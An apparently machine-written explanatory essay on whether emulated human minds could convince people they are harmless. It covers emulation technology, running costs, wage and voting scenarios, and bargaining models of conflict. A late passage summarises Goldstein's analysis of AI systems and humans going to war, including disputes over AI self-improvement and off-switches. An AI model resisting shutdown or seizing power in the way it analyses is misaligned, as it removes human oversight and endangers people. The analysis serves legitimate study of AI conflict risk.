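# Whether Emulated Minds Could Persuade Humans That They Are Harmless

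## What an emulated mind is and what people would have to be convinced of

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a human mind into software. Technicians would scan a person's brain in enough detail to record its wiring and chemistry, turn the scan into a computer model, and run the model so that it thinks and behaves as the person did. The working copy is an emulation, which some writers call an upload or an em. Nobody has made one. A small literature covers what would happen if somebody did, and several of the writers expect trouble between emulations and biological humans. Frightened humans might restrict emulations by banning them, limiting their copying or speed, or denying them rights. Whether they would do so depends partly on whether they believed the emulations were harmless, and they would need some reason to believe it.

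### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording, mapping and modelling. Neuroscientists first record a living brain at work, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a neuron fires. After death, technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron and every synapse (the junction between two neurons), and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome. Finally, modellers write equations for each neuron, use the recordings to set their numbers, and connect the model to a real or simulated body that supplies sights and sounds and carries out movements. Because mapping destroys the brain, people could not compare the copy side by side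 with the living original.

A program can imitate someone without being an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues follow a definition that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew up in 2008. Under it, a model is a simulation if it only gives the same outputs as the brain, and an emulation if the same internal causes also produce those outputs. Their example of imitation is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either recall the memory or recognize that it had none.

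Once a mind is a program, whoever controls the computer can copy it, speed it up, save it and edit it, which nobody can do to a biological human.

Copying an emulation means copying a very large file. All the emulations that descend from one scanned person form a copy family, whose members share every memory up to the moment of copying and form separate memories afterward. Elections, juries and welfare systems all count people, and their rules depend on one person being unable to become a thousand within hours.

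An emulation's speed depends on its hardware. At 1,000 times human speed, it would experience 1,000 years of subjective time in one calendar year. If a parliament debated a bill for a week, the emulation would have about 19 subjective years to prepare its reply.

A saved emulation could outlast the machine it ran on, spend a prison sentence in storage, or restart from a point before it learned something inconvenient. Someone could also steal it. Editing is harder than the other three because purposeful editing requires a great deal of understanding of how the brain works, while copying and saving require none. Crude editing might still come early. Antidepressants change how people process emotion and benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and an operator could look for the corresponding settings in an emulation and change them without its consent.

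### The technology in late 2026

In his essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, says an emulation must contain a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. The best models of it crawl in a realistic zigzag but do not learn. Even for this worm, data are limited, since nobody has recorded more than about half of its neurons at once. In 2024, a group at Berkeley ran a model of the whole wiring diagram of the fruit fly, which has some 140,000 neurons. They fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons and got firing patterns that resembled those of real flies, along with feeding and grooming. Schons points out that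 the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and that the model did not fly, socialise, learn or sing.

In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fruit fly's entire nervous system, which The Transmitter covered in *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues used the fly's wiring as a fixed network to steer a simulated body. They trained the system by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful attempts.

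In March, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of the virtual animal moving about. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon had assembled the fly from three published datasets and joined the parts by reinforcement learning. Within weeks, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington attached a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained it in a similar way, and it walked too. Reviewers of the group's preprint, *The digital sphinx*, agreed that Eon deserved the challenge because it had published no paper or code, but they faulted the group for skipping an obvious control, a randomly wired network. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, conceded that the fly was not a full copy. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain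 emulation, called for agreed criteria of success. Proper walking is weak evidence that the fly's own brain dynamics produce it, and the same caution would apply to pleasant conversation from an emulated person.

Researchers have simulated mammalian brains at a much larger scale than they have mapped them. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which an international team ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team drew on databases of cell types and connections; nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. Their simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed, and they had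 extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. The largest piece of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution measures about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully checked neurons in it.

None of these models holds a particular person's memories. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (September 2026) still treats a continually learning copy of a single brain as a goal. A newer Stanford project plans to collect five years of data for a digital twin of the human brain, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its usefulness and feasibility.

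The summary of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. Schons puts the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and the first human one in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, provided that emulations of small animals succeed. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human one could be off by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates "likely a few decades", but this is hardly independent, since an Allen Institute scientist co-wrote the report. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) gives even odds of arrival by 2064 if emulation is possible at all, with the middle half of its scenarios between 2053 and 2080. Sandberg described the model's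 inputs as largely his own guesses.

The first human-scale models may also be less than a person. Schons expects them to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. A generic mind would not copy a particular brain, so it would not be an emulation as defined here, and it would have no old friends to vouch for it. Early models may also be unable to learn. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum requirements for an emulation's neurons, wiring, cell types and timing, but does not include the ability to learn. A mind that could not form new memories could hardly keep a promise, because it would not remember making it.

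### What one emulation would cost to run

A rough 2026 calculation, using the 2025 report's hardware figures, puts a single human emulation at about 20,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip) and $40,000 an hour. It models neurons in fair detail, dividing each into five electrical compartments. Recomputing every neuron and synapse at every step would take 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, or about 200,000 chips, and moving data between memory and processor would at least double that. Most of this work is unnecessary because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second. Updating each synapse only when a signal reaches it cuts the work by a factor of 10 to 50, which more than offsets the extra load of long-term learning.

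Memory then becomes the limit. Storing the state of all the synapses takes 3 to 5 petabytes, and one H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The calculation gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central value of 20,000, and uses a price of two dollars an hour per chip. But dividing 3 petabytes by 80 gigabytes gives 37,500 chips, so the central value holds only if engineers can shrink the stored state to about half its size or less. Schons also gives a figure of 20,000 chips, but for the simplest possible neurons, and the match is partly luck.

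The need to coordinate chips limits how fast an emulation can run. Each step covers 100 microseconds of brain time, and every chip must finish it before any chip can start the next. The computing alone takes about 11 microseconds per step, so ten times human speed, which allows only 10, is too fast. Five times human speed allows 20, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. An hour of subjective time would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with perhaps $200 for an hour of a senior professional's work. One forecast is that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of that stock would run 20 emulations, and all of it would run 2,000.

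Most political scenarios instead assume emulations that are cheap, run hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, and soon outnumber them. The two pictures conflict less than they seem to, because the first uses today's chips and nobody expects a human emulation today. Sandberg asked how many emulations a million dollars would pay for in the year the technology arrives. He thought an emulation could compete with a human worker at roughly that price. The answer depended on whether computing power, scanning or neuroscience was the last to be ready. In the 56 per cent of his scenarios where it was computing power, a million dollars paid for one emulation at most. Where it was scanning or neuroscience, computers had kept improving in the meantime, so the same money often paid for many. The number reached about a thousand in the densest cluster of scenarios, and billions in a long tail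 that Sandberg hesitated to believe.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* names experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier now. If that stays true, Sandberg's model suggests that emulated minds would be abundant. That is still a long way off, since buying 20,000 chips for a million dollars would require a price of 50 dollars a chip. His model also implies that a late breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, after years in which most people had dismissed the field, and would leave them little time to get used to the idea.

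Which fears make sense depends on which scenario comes true. The grouping below is inferred from the cost figures, not from what people have told researchers they fear.

| Fear | A few costly emulations | Many cheap, fast emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations undercut human wages | Weak, at 40 to 200 times a professional's hourly cost | Strong |
| One copy family outvotes everybody else | Weak, with at most a few thousand emulations in the world | Strong |
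| Emulations out-plan governments | Weak at five times human speed | Strong at 1,000 times |
| An owner edits an emulation into an obedient tool | Strong, and the owner would be a state or a very large firm | Strong, with far more possible owners |
| Somebody steals a saved mind | Moderate, since running it takes a data centre | Strong |

Editing is the fear that survives in both columns, and in the costly world it is largely a fear of the owner.

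### Harmless in what sense, and accepted as what

Someone who calls an emulation harmless may mean that it has no present wish to harm anybody, that it will have no such wish after copying, editing or selection, or that it has no power to harm, whatever it wishes. Each claim needs a different kind of proof. The first requires judging the emulation's present character, and people have long experience of judging character, with mixed success. The second requires predicting what its descendants will want, though someone else may control them. The third depends on chips, network access and the number of emulations, and an inspector could check much of this without knowing anything about the mind. Such an inspection looks feasible if an emulation needs 20,000 chips, which are difficult to hide, but not if it fits on a desk.

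Acceptance also has levels. Humans might let an emulation run, then let it work and own property, and then grant it political rights. An opinion poll or a statute that shows acceptance at one level is little evidence of acceptance at the next.

Suppose a hospital scans a well-liked pharmacist after her death and runs one emulation of her at human speed. Her old colleagues talk with her for a month and become certain that she wishes nobody ill. They may still oppose letting anyone copy her. A firm that leased out a thousand copies would keep the ones that customers preferred, copy those again, and perhaps adjust a few that complained. After ten rounds, the surviving copies might have few of her scruples. Her colleagues, who trust her but not these later copies, could reasonably let her run and pay her a wage but refuse her a vote that every copy would inherit. An emulated murderer presents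 the reverse case. Nobody trusts his wishes, but people might consider him harmless enough to run on a slow machine with no outside connection, though not harmless enough to be allowed anything more.

Which claim matters most probably depends on the level of acceptance at stake. Permission to run in isolation requires little more than a lack of power. Work and property give an emulated mind more power, because money buys hardware, which lets it run faster and make more copies. Political rights last for decades and would pass to all of a mind's copies, so they depend most on the second claim, which is also the hardest to prove.

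No human has ever had to decide whether to trust an emulation, so all the evidence on how people would decide is indirect. Few authors have written on the question itself, mainly the economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley, and Sandberg, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, all three associated with Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute. Their economic scenarios describe what emulations might offer humans in exchange for toleration, and bargaining models from political science describe when a fearful side attacks or holds back. Research on how well people can judge each other's intentions bears on the first two claims of harmlessness. Surveys record what people now say about uploaded and artificial minds, and experiments on persuasion and on contact between groups measure how much such opinions change. The remaining evidence is how societies have treated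 groups and technologies they feared, and how law and the public now treat AI systems that seem to have minds.

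## Economic scenarios and the bargains offered to humans

An emulation that wished nobody harm could still put people out of work. Proof of its good character would not answer that fear, so economists who write about emulations have looked for something humans could get in return for tolerating them. Hanson (1994) proposed the first such bargain in *If Uploads Come First*, arguing that emulations would push wages down sharply but make the world so much richer that nearly everybody could gain by accepting them. He thought that if voters forced governments to act, governments should tax emulations rather than ban them.

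### How copying lowers wages and adds wealth

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would start without her job, her spouse or her paintings and would live on what it earned. She agrees if she thinks such a life is worth having. If lawyers earn well above the least she would accept, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its salary. More copies can be made on the same terms. Each one lowers the going rate, and copying stops only when the rate reaches the lowest wage that any capable emulated lawyer will take. A few willing people are enough for this to happen, as long as they cannot all agree to keep pay high. The world then has more contract lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of one woman, and many of the earlier lawyers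 have no work.

Human lawyers would have to compete at that wage, which depends on the price of computing and may be far below the cost of food and rent. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies a more recent version of the argument to AI workers. In its scenario, wages fall because the number of workers grows faster than the physical capital they work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would require extensive planning and slow permitting.

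All this depends on copies being cheap. Running an emulation on today's chips would cost too much to threaten human lawyers' jobs. Hanson also assumed that people would learn to copy brains before they learned to write software with human abilities, which looks much less likely now than it did in 1994. If AI took most jobs first, human wages would already have fallen when emulations arrived, and people would have less to blame them for. Hanson's advice to save and diversify investments was the same in either case.

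Falling wages need not make the economy as a whole poorer. Hanson defines total wealth as the market value of everything that yields an income, including land, company shares and people's skills. A human's skills lose value when copies can do the same work, but most other things gain value because many more workers can use them. Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a shortage of workers normally holds down returns on capital, just as a third hammer is less useful than the first two to someone with only two hands. Copying emulations would relieve that shortage. Humans would share in the gain if they owned parts of the firms that lend to emulations, since each copy would spend a large part of its pay on repaying its loan.

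Hanson set conditions for this. Emulations would have to compete for loans, and the law would have to let lenders hold a family of copies to its debts, for instance by refusing credit to any copy whose relatives had defaulted on purpose. Ordinary people would have to own a little of everything. He suggested letting them swap part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, but worried that they would not bother and would "later demand that politicians fix their mistake".

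He argues that a ban would only postpone the trouble, because some other country would develop the technology or people would copy themselves in secret. Computers would get cheaper in the meantime, so when the ban failed, the first emulations would be fast and easy to copy. Copies of a few dozen people might then fill nearly every kind of job before anyone else could join them. Delay would therefore make the change more sudden and its rewards more unequal. A tax on emulations and copies would slow growth somewhat, but the economy would still grow faster than without them, and the government could give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose.

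In a footnote, Hanson admitted that such a tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately. He may have overstated this problem. A copy that already works for the least it will accept cannot absorb a tax, so either its employer pays it more or nobody makes the copy. Much of the burden would then fall on employers and on the owners of land and machines, and the tax would also support the wages of humans who compete with copies. Hanson did not make this argument, which applies ordinary reasoning about who bears a tax. In the same article, he warned against especially heavy taxes on emulations because he thought that integrating them into society was the best way to keep the peace.

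### Humans as retired owners

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) keeps the argument but makes the change more extreme. In 1994 he thought some human jobs would last for a while, with janitors keeping theirs longer than programmers. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview about the book, he expected all humans to have to retire quickly, though as a group they would be rich and getting richer. In his scenario, emulations typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Most are copies of the few hundred most suitable people, and their wages barely cover the cost of running them. The book assumes that the economy doubles every month. The era may last only a year or two of calendar time, and Hanson does not claim to know what would follow.

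Humans can retire comfortably in this scenario because they start out owning all the land, shares, bonds and patents from which the emulation economy grows. Hanson calls it a reasonable hope that they would keep a good part of this wealth. Workers today do not kill pensioners and take their houses, partly because some pensioners are their parents and friends, and partely because doing so would damage laws and banks that the workers also need. Emulations would also retire, to slower and cheaper speeds, and could face the same kind of robbery.

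Bryan Caplan (2016), Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, was not reassured. He argued that emulations with human psychology would soon develop a separate identity and would probably do terrible things to the first humans who met them. He calculated that if each generation of emulations had only a half per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance in one calendar year would be about 40 per cent. That figure implies about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40, and the chance would be about 18 per cent, which is still a large risk. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same in every generation, but a legal order that had lasted for 39 generations might be more likely to survive the fortieth. Hanson replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee.

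Others share Caplan's worry. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened at their historical rate, but in digital time, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. They conclude that humans would need an extremely stable peace and strong protection of their property. A LessWrong contributor asked what happened to an earlier class of owners in *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*. Shareholders can easily defend their stakes today because courts and large financial institutions will back them.

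### Who could be persuaded

Suppose that property is safe, and that emulations cut wages by 90 per cent while the yearly return on capital rises from 5 to 50 per cent. These numbers are invented. If a woman earns $40,000 a year and owns $100,000 in shares, her total income rises from $45,000 to $54,000. If her neighbour has the same job but owns only $10,000 in shares, his falls from $40,500 to $9,000. Each loses $36,000 in wages and would need $80,000 in shares to make up the loss.

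Now suppose a town has 100 workers on the same wage, of whom 20 own a million dollars each and the other 80 own $10,000 each. Emulations more than double the town's total income, from about $5 million to $10.8 million, but ruin four voters in five. Hanson's claim that everybody could gain is still correct, since a tax of just over 30 per cent on the winners' gains would cover every loss. Until somebody levies that tax, the 80 have no reason to welcome emulations, however friendly. In this example, whether people can be persuaded depends on what they own rather than on how much total wealth grows.

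How much they need to own depends heavily on growth.

| Yearly return on capital once emulations arrive | Savings needed to replace $36,000 in wages |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $720,000 |
| 50 per cent | $80,000 |
| 100 per cent | About $38,000 |
| 365 per cent | $10,000 |

If savings doubled every month along with the economy Hanson forecasts, $10 would grow to about $41,000 in a year, and only people with no savings would lose. Hanson supports his figure with estimates that a factory can already produce machines equal to its own in one to three months, and with the large jumps in growth that followed farming and industry. Caplan puts the odds of monthly doubling at one in a million, even if emulations arrive. He says that zoning alone could hold growth back, and that every further doubling would meet new obstacles. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. Growth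 that slow would put most people near the top row of the table. That row is probably too pessimistic, because whatever slowed the economy would also slow the making of copies and soften the fall in wages. But Hanson, the economist most confident that humans would be rich, also has the least believable growth forecast, and a person with $10,000 would be unwise to rely on it.

Technology firms make similar promises about AI. *Life after work*, an essay from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, claims that owning even a little capital will probably pay for a comfortable retirement, and that most families already have pensions or a house. The man with $10,000 would need a return of 365 per cent a year to retire comfortably. The essay also calculates, more modestly, that if American output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose in step, the government could pay every adult over $150,000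 a year from the age of 18. That would save him, but only if the government decided to pay him, and what he owns would make no difference.

Insurance might help people who own little. In *Robots-Took-Most-Jobs Insurance*, Hanson suggests defining a trigger, such as a fall in the share of people in the labour force from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent within ten years. A fund of shares, bonds and property would issue two kinds of claim, one that pays only if the fall happens by a set date and one that pays only if it does not. Workers would buy the first kind and investors the second. If market prices implied a one-in-ten chance of the fall, a dollar would buy ten dollars of cover. The neighbour could then protect his whole income by spending $7,000 of his $10,000, which he would lose if the fall did not happen by the set date. If he waited until prices implied even odds, the same protection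 would cost $63,000. The scheme therefore works only for people who take emulations seriously years in advance.

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that existing humanity might control a significant part of all natural resources and wealth, for example 10 per cent, spread broadly, and that everyone should at least have access to a fantastically good life. They also compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and digital minds, assuming the digital minds would benefit from resources far more than humans do. Giving everything to either side satisfies only that side. Giving the digital minds 99.99 per cent leaves them almost as well off as having everything, and humans might find their 0.01 per cent more than 90 per cent as good as having it all, because the total would be so large. Like Hanson's bargain, this depends on enormous growth, but it would guarantee humans a share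 even if they had not invested beforehand.

Hanson conceded that a government trying to make such a deal would have trouble identifying the losers, and that political systems have often missed bargains that would have benefited everyone. The record on foreign trade seems to support his doubts. Economists defend trade with the same argument about total wealth, and Meyers and Besanko, in *Adjusting to Automation*, expect automation to resemble the last quarter-century of global trade, with losses that fall unevenly by income, social group and region. In 1962 the US Congress set up a programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, to compensate workers who lost their jobs to imports, but in 2022 it let the programme stop taking new applicants.

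The comparison is imperfect because workers who lost their jobs to imports were a minority, while the losers in the example are 80 of 100 voters. A majority that large could vote itself compensation, but it could just as easily vote for a ban, which would not require anyone to trust that the payments would continue. Starting the payments before the first copies went to work would make the offer easier to believe.

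### Caplan's docile slaves

Caplan doubts that anybody would offer emulations a bargain. Most people would not see them as human, and neither would the law. Humans would decide which brains to copy and where the copies woke up, and they would follow their own interest because no moral or legal barrier would stop them. He argues that the only selfish reason to treat a worker better than a slave is that the owner cannot tell how much the worker is capable of. Copying would remove that reason, because an owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, see what they achieved, and then hold every other copy to the same standard under threat of pain. Owners would also choose docile people to copy, because a docile slave saves them the expense of torture. Caplan concludes that a large majority of emulations would be effectively slaves with little human personality. He regards this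 as a splendid outcome because he does not think they would be conscious.

If he is right, emulations would have only permission to run. Humans would not need to judge the emulations' characters, because selection for docility would already have dealt with the fear that emulations might someday want to do harm.

Hanson replies in *The Future of Slavery* that total control by pain suited rowing galleys, digging silver and picking cotton. When the work needed judgement or gave slaves a chance to sabotage it, owners tended to give them more freedom and let them keep some of what they earned. Most emulated jobs would be complex, so he expects that an investor would do about as well by lending to an emulation as by owning one. He adds that slaves have usually been a minority, about 10 per cent in the Roman Empire and the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called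 this review of history too quick and some of its statements simply wrong. The American figure is too low, since the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as slaves, but the argument about complex work does not depend on it.

Docility would also have a drawback for owners. Hanson found no data on whether slave buyers valued it, but in personality research it is linked mainly to neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. In *My Caplan Turing Test* he adds that owners would put docility above other qualities only if rebellions were frequent and costly. In that case, either the rebellions or the dullness of workers chosen to prevent them would make slaves less competitive than free emulations. Caplan replies that research on motivation deals with workers who can quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and they quickly built him a bomb because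 they feared for their lives. This is a single case, and the scientists had not been chosen for docility or stripped of their personalities, so it is better evidence that fear can motivate workers than that docile workers can be productive.

In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey argued that if emulated slaves run at 1,000 times human speed, an owner who checks on them once a day is checking about once every three years of their time. Other emulations would therefore have to supervise them, and McCluskey said Caplan would need to explain why those supervisors would side with the owner.

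Hanson also notes in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned expect decent treatment or somebody kills them against their will. He pictures successful volunteers at the height of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. They could negotiate terms before the scan, while they still had lawyers and votes, but those terms would protect later copies only as long as the law against slavery stayed in force. Hanson concedes that if slavery became legal, a single enslaved emulation of a productive person could supply copies for a whole industry.

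The possibility of editing emulated minds further weakens Hanson's position. The blogger Scott Alexander agrees that slavery would offer little advantage over free workers who already earn bare subsistence. But in *Book Review*, he expects employers to give emulations the equivalent of stimulants without bodily side effects, and perhaps to control the part of the brain that produces pleasure. He considers this worse than slavery because the worker would never want to think about anything except the task. The evidence about slaves and docile employees comes from people whose brains nobody could edit. Hanson is probably right about the first emulations, which people will barely know how to alter, but less likely to be right about later ones, made after years of experiments on copies.

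Bostrom and Shulman propose that a digital mind capable of informed consent should not be put to work without it. They add that consent would not be enough, because the market could fill with exploited copies of one unusually compliant individual, all of which had agreed.

Caplan offers very little evidence about how far people would sympathise with emulations. He expects people to treat them much like characters in a video game, and he points to *Twilight Zone* episodes in which attitudes change as soon as somebody turns out to be a machine. Even if he is right, slavery would not help the man with $10,000. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reports Caplan's view that humans would hold all the wealth and emulations none, but that wealth would belong to the humans who own emulations or shares. A docile slave would undercut the neighbour's wage as much as a free emulation would, so the neighbour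 would have the same reasons to vote for a ban.

### Votes for copies

Free emulations would also raise the question of who makes the laws. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and one million emulations, each with one vote, and the number of emulations doubles every month. After seven months there would be 128 million emulations, enough to win any election if they voted together. After only three months there would be eight million, enough to reverse the result if humans split 52 to 48. This would not require a conspiracy, because copies of one person would tend to agree.

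Bostrom and Shulman describe two possible responses once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause. A country can change the rule of one person, one vote, or it can regulate the creation of minds. Under regulation, every lawful emulation could keep a full vote, but the state would have to know what was running on every machine able to hold a mind, including private ones. They suggest that the inspector might itself be a digital mind, which would search a computer, report whether it had found a crime, and then forget everything else. They would also let the law limit the political power of copies made illegally in bulk. Such a copy would have the same moral status as any other and would have done nothing wrong, but if it could vote, people could win elections by breaking the copying law.

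The main alternative is for a copy family to share one vote. *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion started by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, contains a simple version in which whoever makes a copy divides their voting power with it. Copying then adds no votes, and the balance between parties changes only when somebody changes their mind. Hanson remarked in 1994 that one man, one vote might need substantial modification, and that large copy families would easily find candidates to represent them in a legislature. *The Age of Em* treats such families as a natural unit of political representation.

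Humans would get a very good deal if all emulations descended from the same person shared one vote. If the 128 million emulations descended from 300 people, which fits Hanson's expectation of a few hundred, they would have 300 votes among them. Each copy would hold about one 430,000th of a vote, shared with copies it might have split from a subjective lifetime ago and no longer agreed with. For a copy running at 1,000 times human speed, a government's four-year term would last 4,000 subjective years. The rule would favor humans less over time because emulations need not die. If a million voters a year had their brains scanned at death and kept their votes, emulations would hold 30 million votes after thirty years.

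Other contributors to the discussion suggested making copies wait before they could vote, as children do. The law would have to specify calendar years or the emulation's subjective years, because a fast emulation could live through enough subjective years to reach voting age within a week. Someone else asked whether an emulation running at ten times human speed should have ten votes, since it would live ten times as long under each government. Another replied that speed costs money, so the rule would give more votes to the rich.

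| Remedy | What it asks of humans | What it asks of emulations |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, with limits on copying | To accept emulations as equal voters and let inspectors into private computers | To get permission before copying themselves |
| One vote per copy family | To let the scanned dead go on voting | To accept almost no individual say |
| A waiting period in calendar years | To accept that emulations may outvote them later | To live under laws they had no part in making |
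| Reduced political power for illegal copies | To detect and prove illegal copying | To bear a penalty for what their makers did |

A shared vote is easier to enforce than a limit on copying, because officials would need to know only which family an emulation belonged to, not how many copies were running. But it would not protect wages, which depend on the number of copies. A limit on copying would protect both wages and elections, but it would require much closer surveillance.

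The choice of voting rule also affects the bargain over money. If each emulation had one vote and copying were unlimited, 128 million emulations could repeal the tax that funded the neighbour's $31,500. Allowing one vote per family would prevent this, but it would give 128 million taxpayers 300 votes between them.

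## Bargaining models of restriction and conflict

A tax that supports humans, or a voting rule that protects them, lasts only as long as neither side can do better by breaking it. States face the same problem with treaties. The standard analysis in political science starts from the fact that war is expensive. Two governments that know roughly how a war would end could therefore agree on that result beforehand and avoid the expense. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked what prevents them from doing so.

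### Why a costly war needs a cause

Fearon imagines two players who can share $100 if they agree on a split. Either can choose to fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and any split between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a fight. More generally, if side A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost A an amount a and B an amount b, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists as long as the sides agree about p, can divide what they are disputing, and are not risk-seeking.

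Rational sides may still fail to settle if one has private information and a reason to lie about it. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had much better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved. But Russia would have dismissed any claim of Japanese strength as a boast, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it.

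The other cause is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise once it has the power to break it. A side that is growing stronger will be able to demand more later, whatever it promises now, so its rival may prefer to fight a preventive conflict while the odds are still good. In 1914 Germany and Austria feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war, not that it produced the war by itself.

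In Fearon's model, the declining side can attack even when neither side has bad motives and both understand each other perfectly. It attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. Similarly, everyone might agree that a hospital's emulated pharmacist is kind and still expect a million of her copies to ask for lower taxes and more votes, and to get them. Proof that she has no present wish to harm anybody would not remove that worry. Humans would need some reason to think that her copies would not gain greater bargaining power, or would not use it to demand concessions.

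*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions for war are necessary but not sufficient. It compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The model is therefore more useful for identifying a fragile peace than for predicting when it will fail.

### From states to AI, and from AI to emulations

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems with roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with people's. He sets aside much weaker systems, which pose little threat, and much stronger ones, which would lose almost nothing in a war. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, face sudden shifts in power, and lack the shared customs that keep wars limited, though not all of his reasons apply to emulations.

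| Goldstein's reason to expect trouble | Does it hold for emulations? |
|---|---|
| Tests measure AI abilities badly | Partly. People know what the scanned person could do, but not what a thousand fast copies could do together |
| Nobody can read an AI system's plans from its inner workings | Partly. Nobody can read a brain either, but people have long practice at predicting human behaviour |
| No earlier war of this kind offers a guide | Yes |
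| AI systems and humans may weigh evidence differently | Hardly at first, more so after editing or centuries of subjective time |
| Humans may assume that AI systems will always be docile | Yes |
| Power grows with computing | Yes, since more chips mean more copies or more speed |
| Abilities may jump without warning | Mainly when the first scan works, or when somebody lifts a limit on copying |
| The sides share no customs for limiting a war | Only in part, since emulations remember human customs |

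*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly suggests that people could predict an emulation's behaviour much as they predict one another's, because it derives from a human and should have similar motives. They might lose this ability if the emulation ran much faster than they do.

The row on docility reflects Caplan's view that most emulations would be obedient slaves. A government that agreed with him would put its chance of winning any conflict at 100 per cent and see nobody to bargain with. Refusing to bargain would be harmless if he is right about their obedience, but if he is wrong, the government will have refused every deal before it discovers its error.

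Shifts in power matter most to the argument. Goldstein reports that Fearon later found that rational sides may still be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift, but that a sudden one is more dangerous. If emulations multiplied only as fast as factories produced chips, power would shift fairly gradually, and outsiders could follow the change by counting chips. The late breakthrough in neuroscience that Sandberg's model allows for would be more dangerous, because it could make thousands of emulations affordable at once.

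Some bargains themselves shift power, such as those over an AI system's right to improve itself or an off-switch that it agrees to accept. Goldstein, who gives these examples, doubts that the sides could compromise on either, because even limited self-improvement is a limited gain in power. For emulations the corresponding dispute is about copying, and here the comparison with territory is more hopeful than he suggests. Fearon describes Finland's refusal in 1939 to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. But he adds in a note that this kind of dispute can lead to war only if even the smallest possible concession causes a large jump in one side's chance of winning a war. A government could make small concessions to emulations by licensing copies one at a time and raising a speed limit by one per cent a year. It could not hand over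 the file of a saved mind in small steps, because once somebody has released the file, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back.

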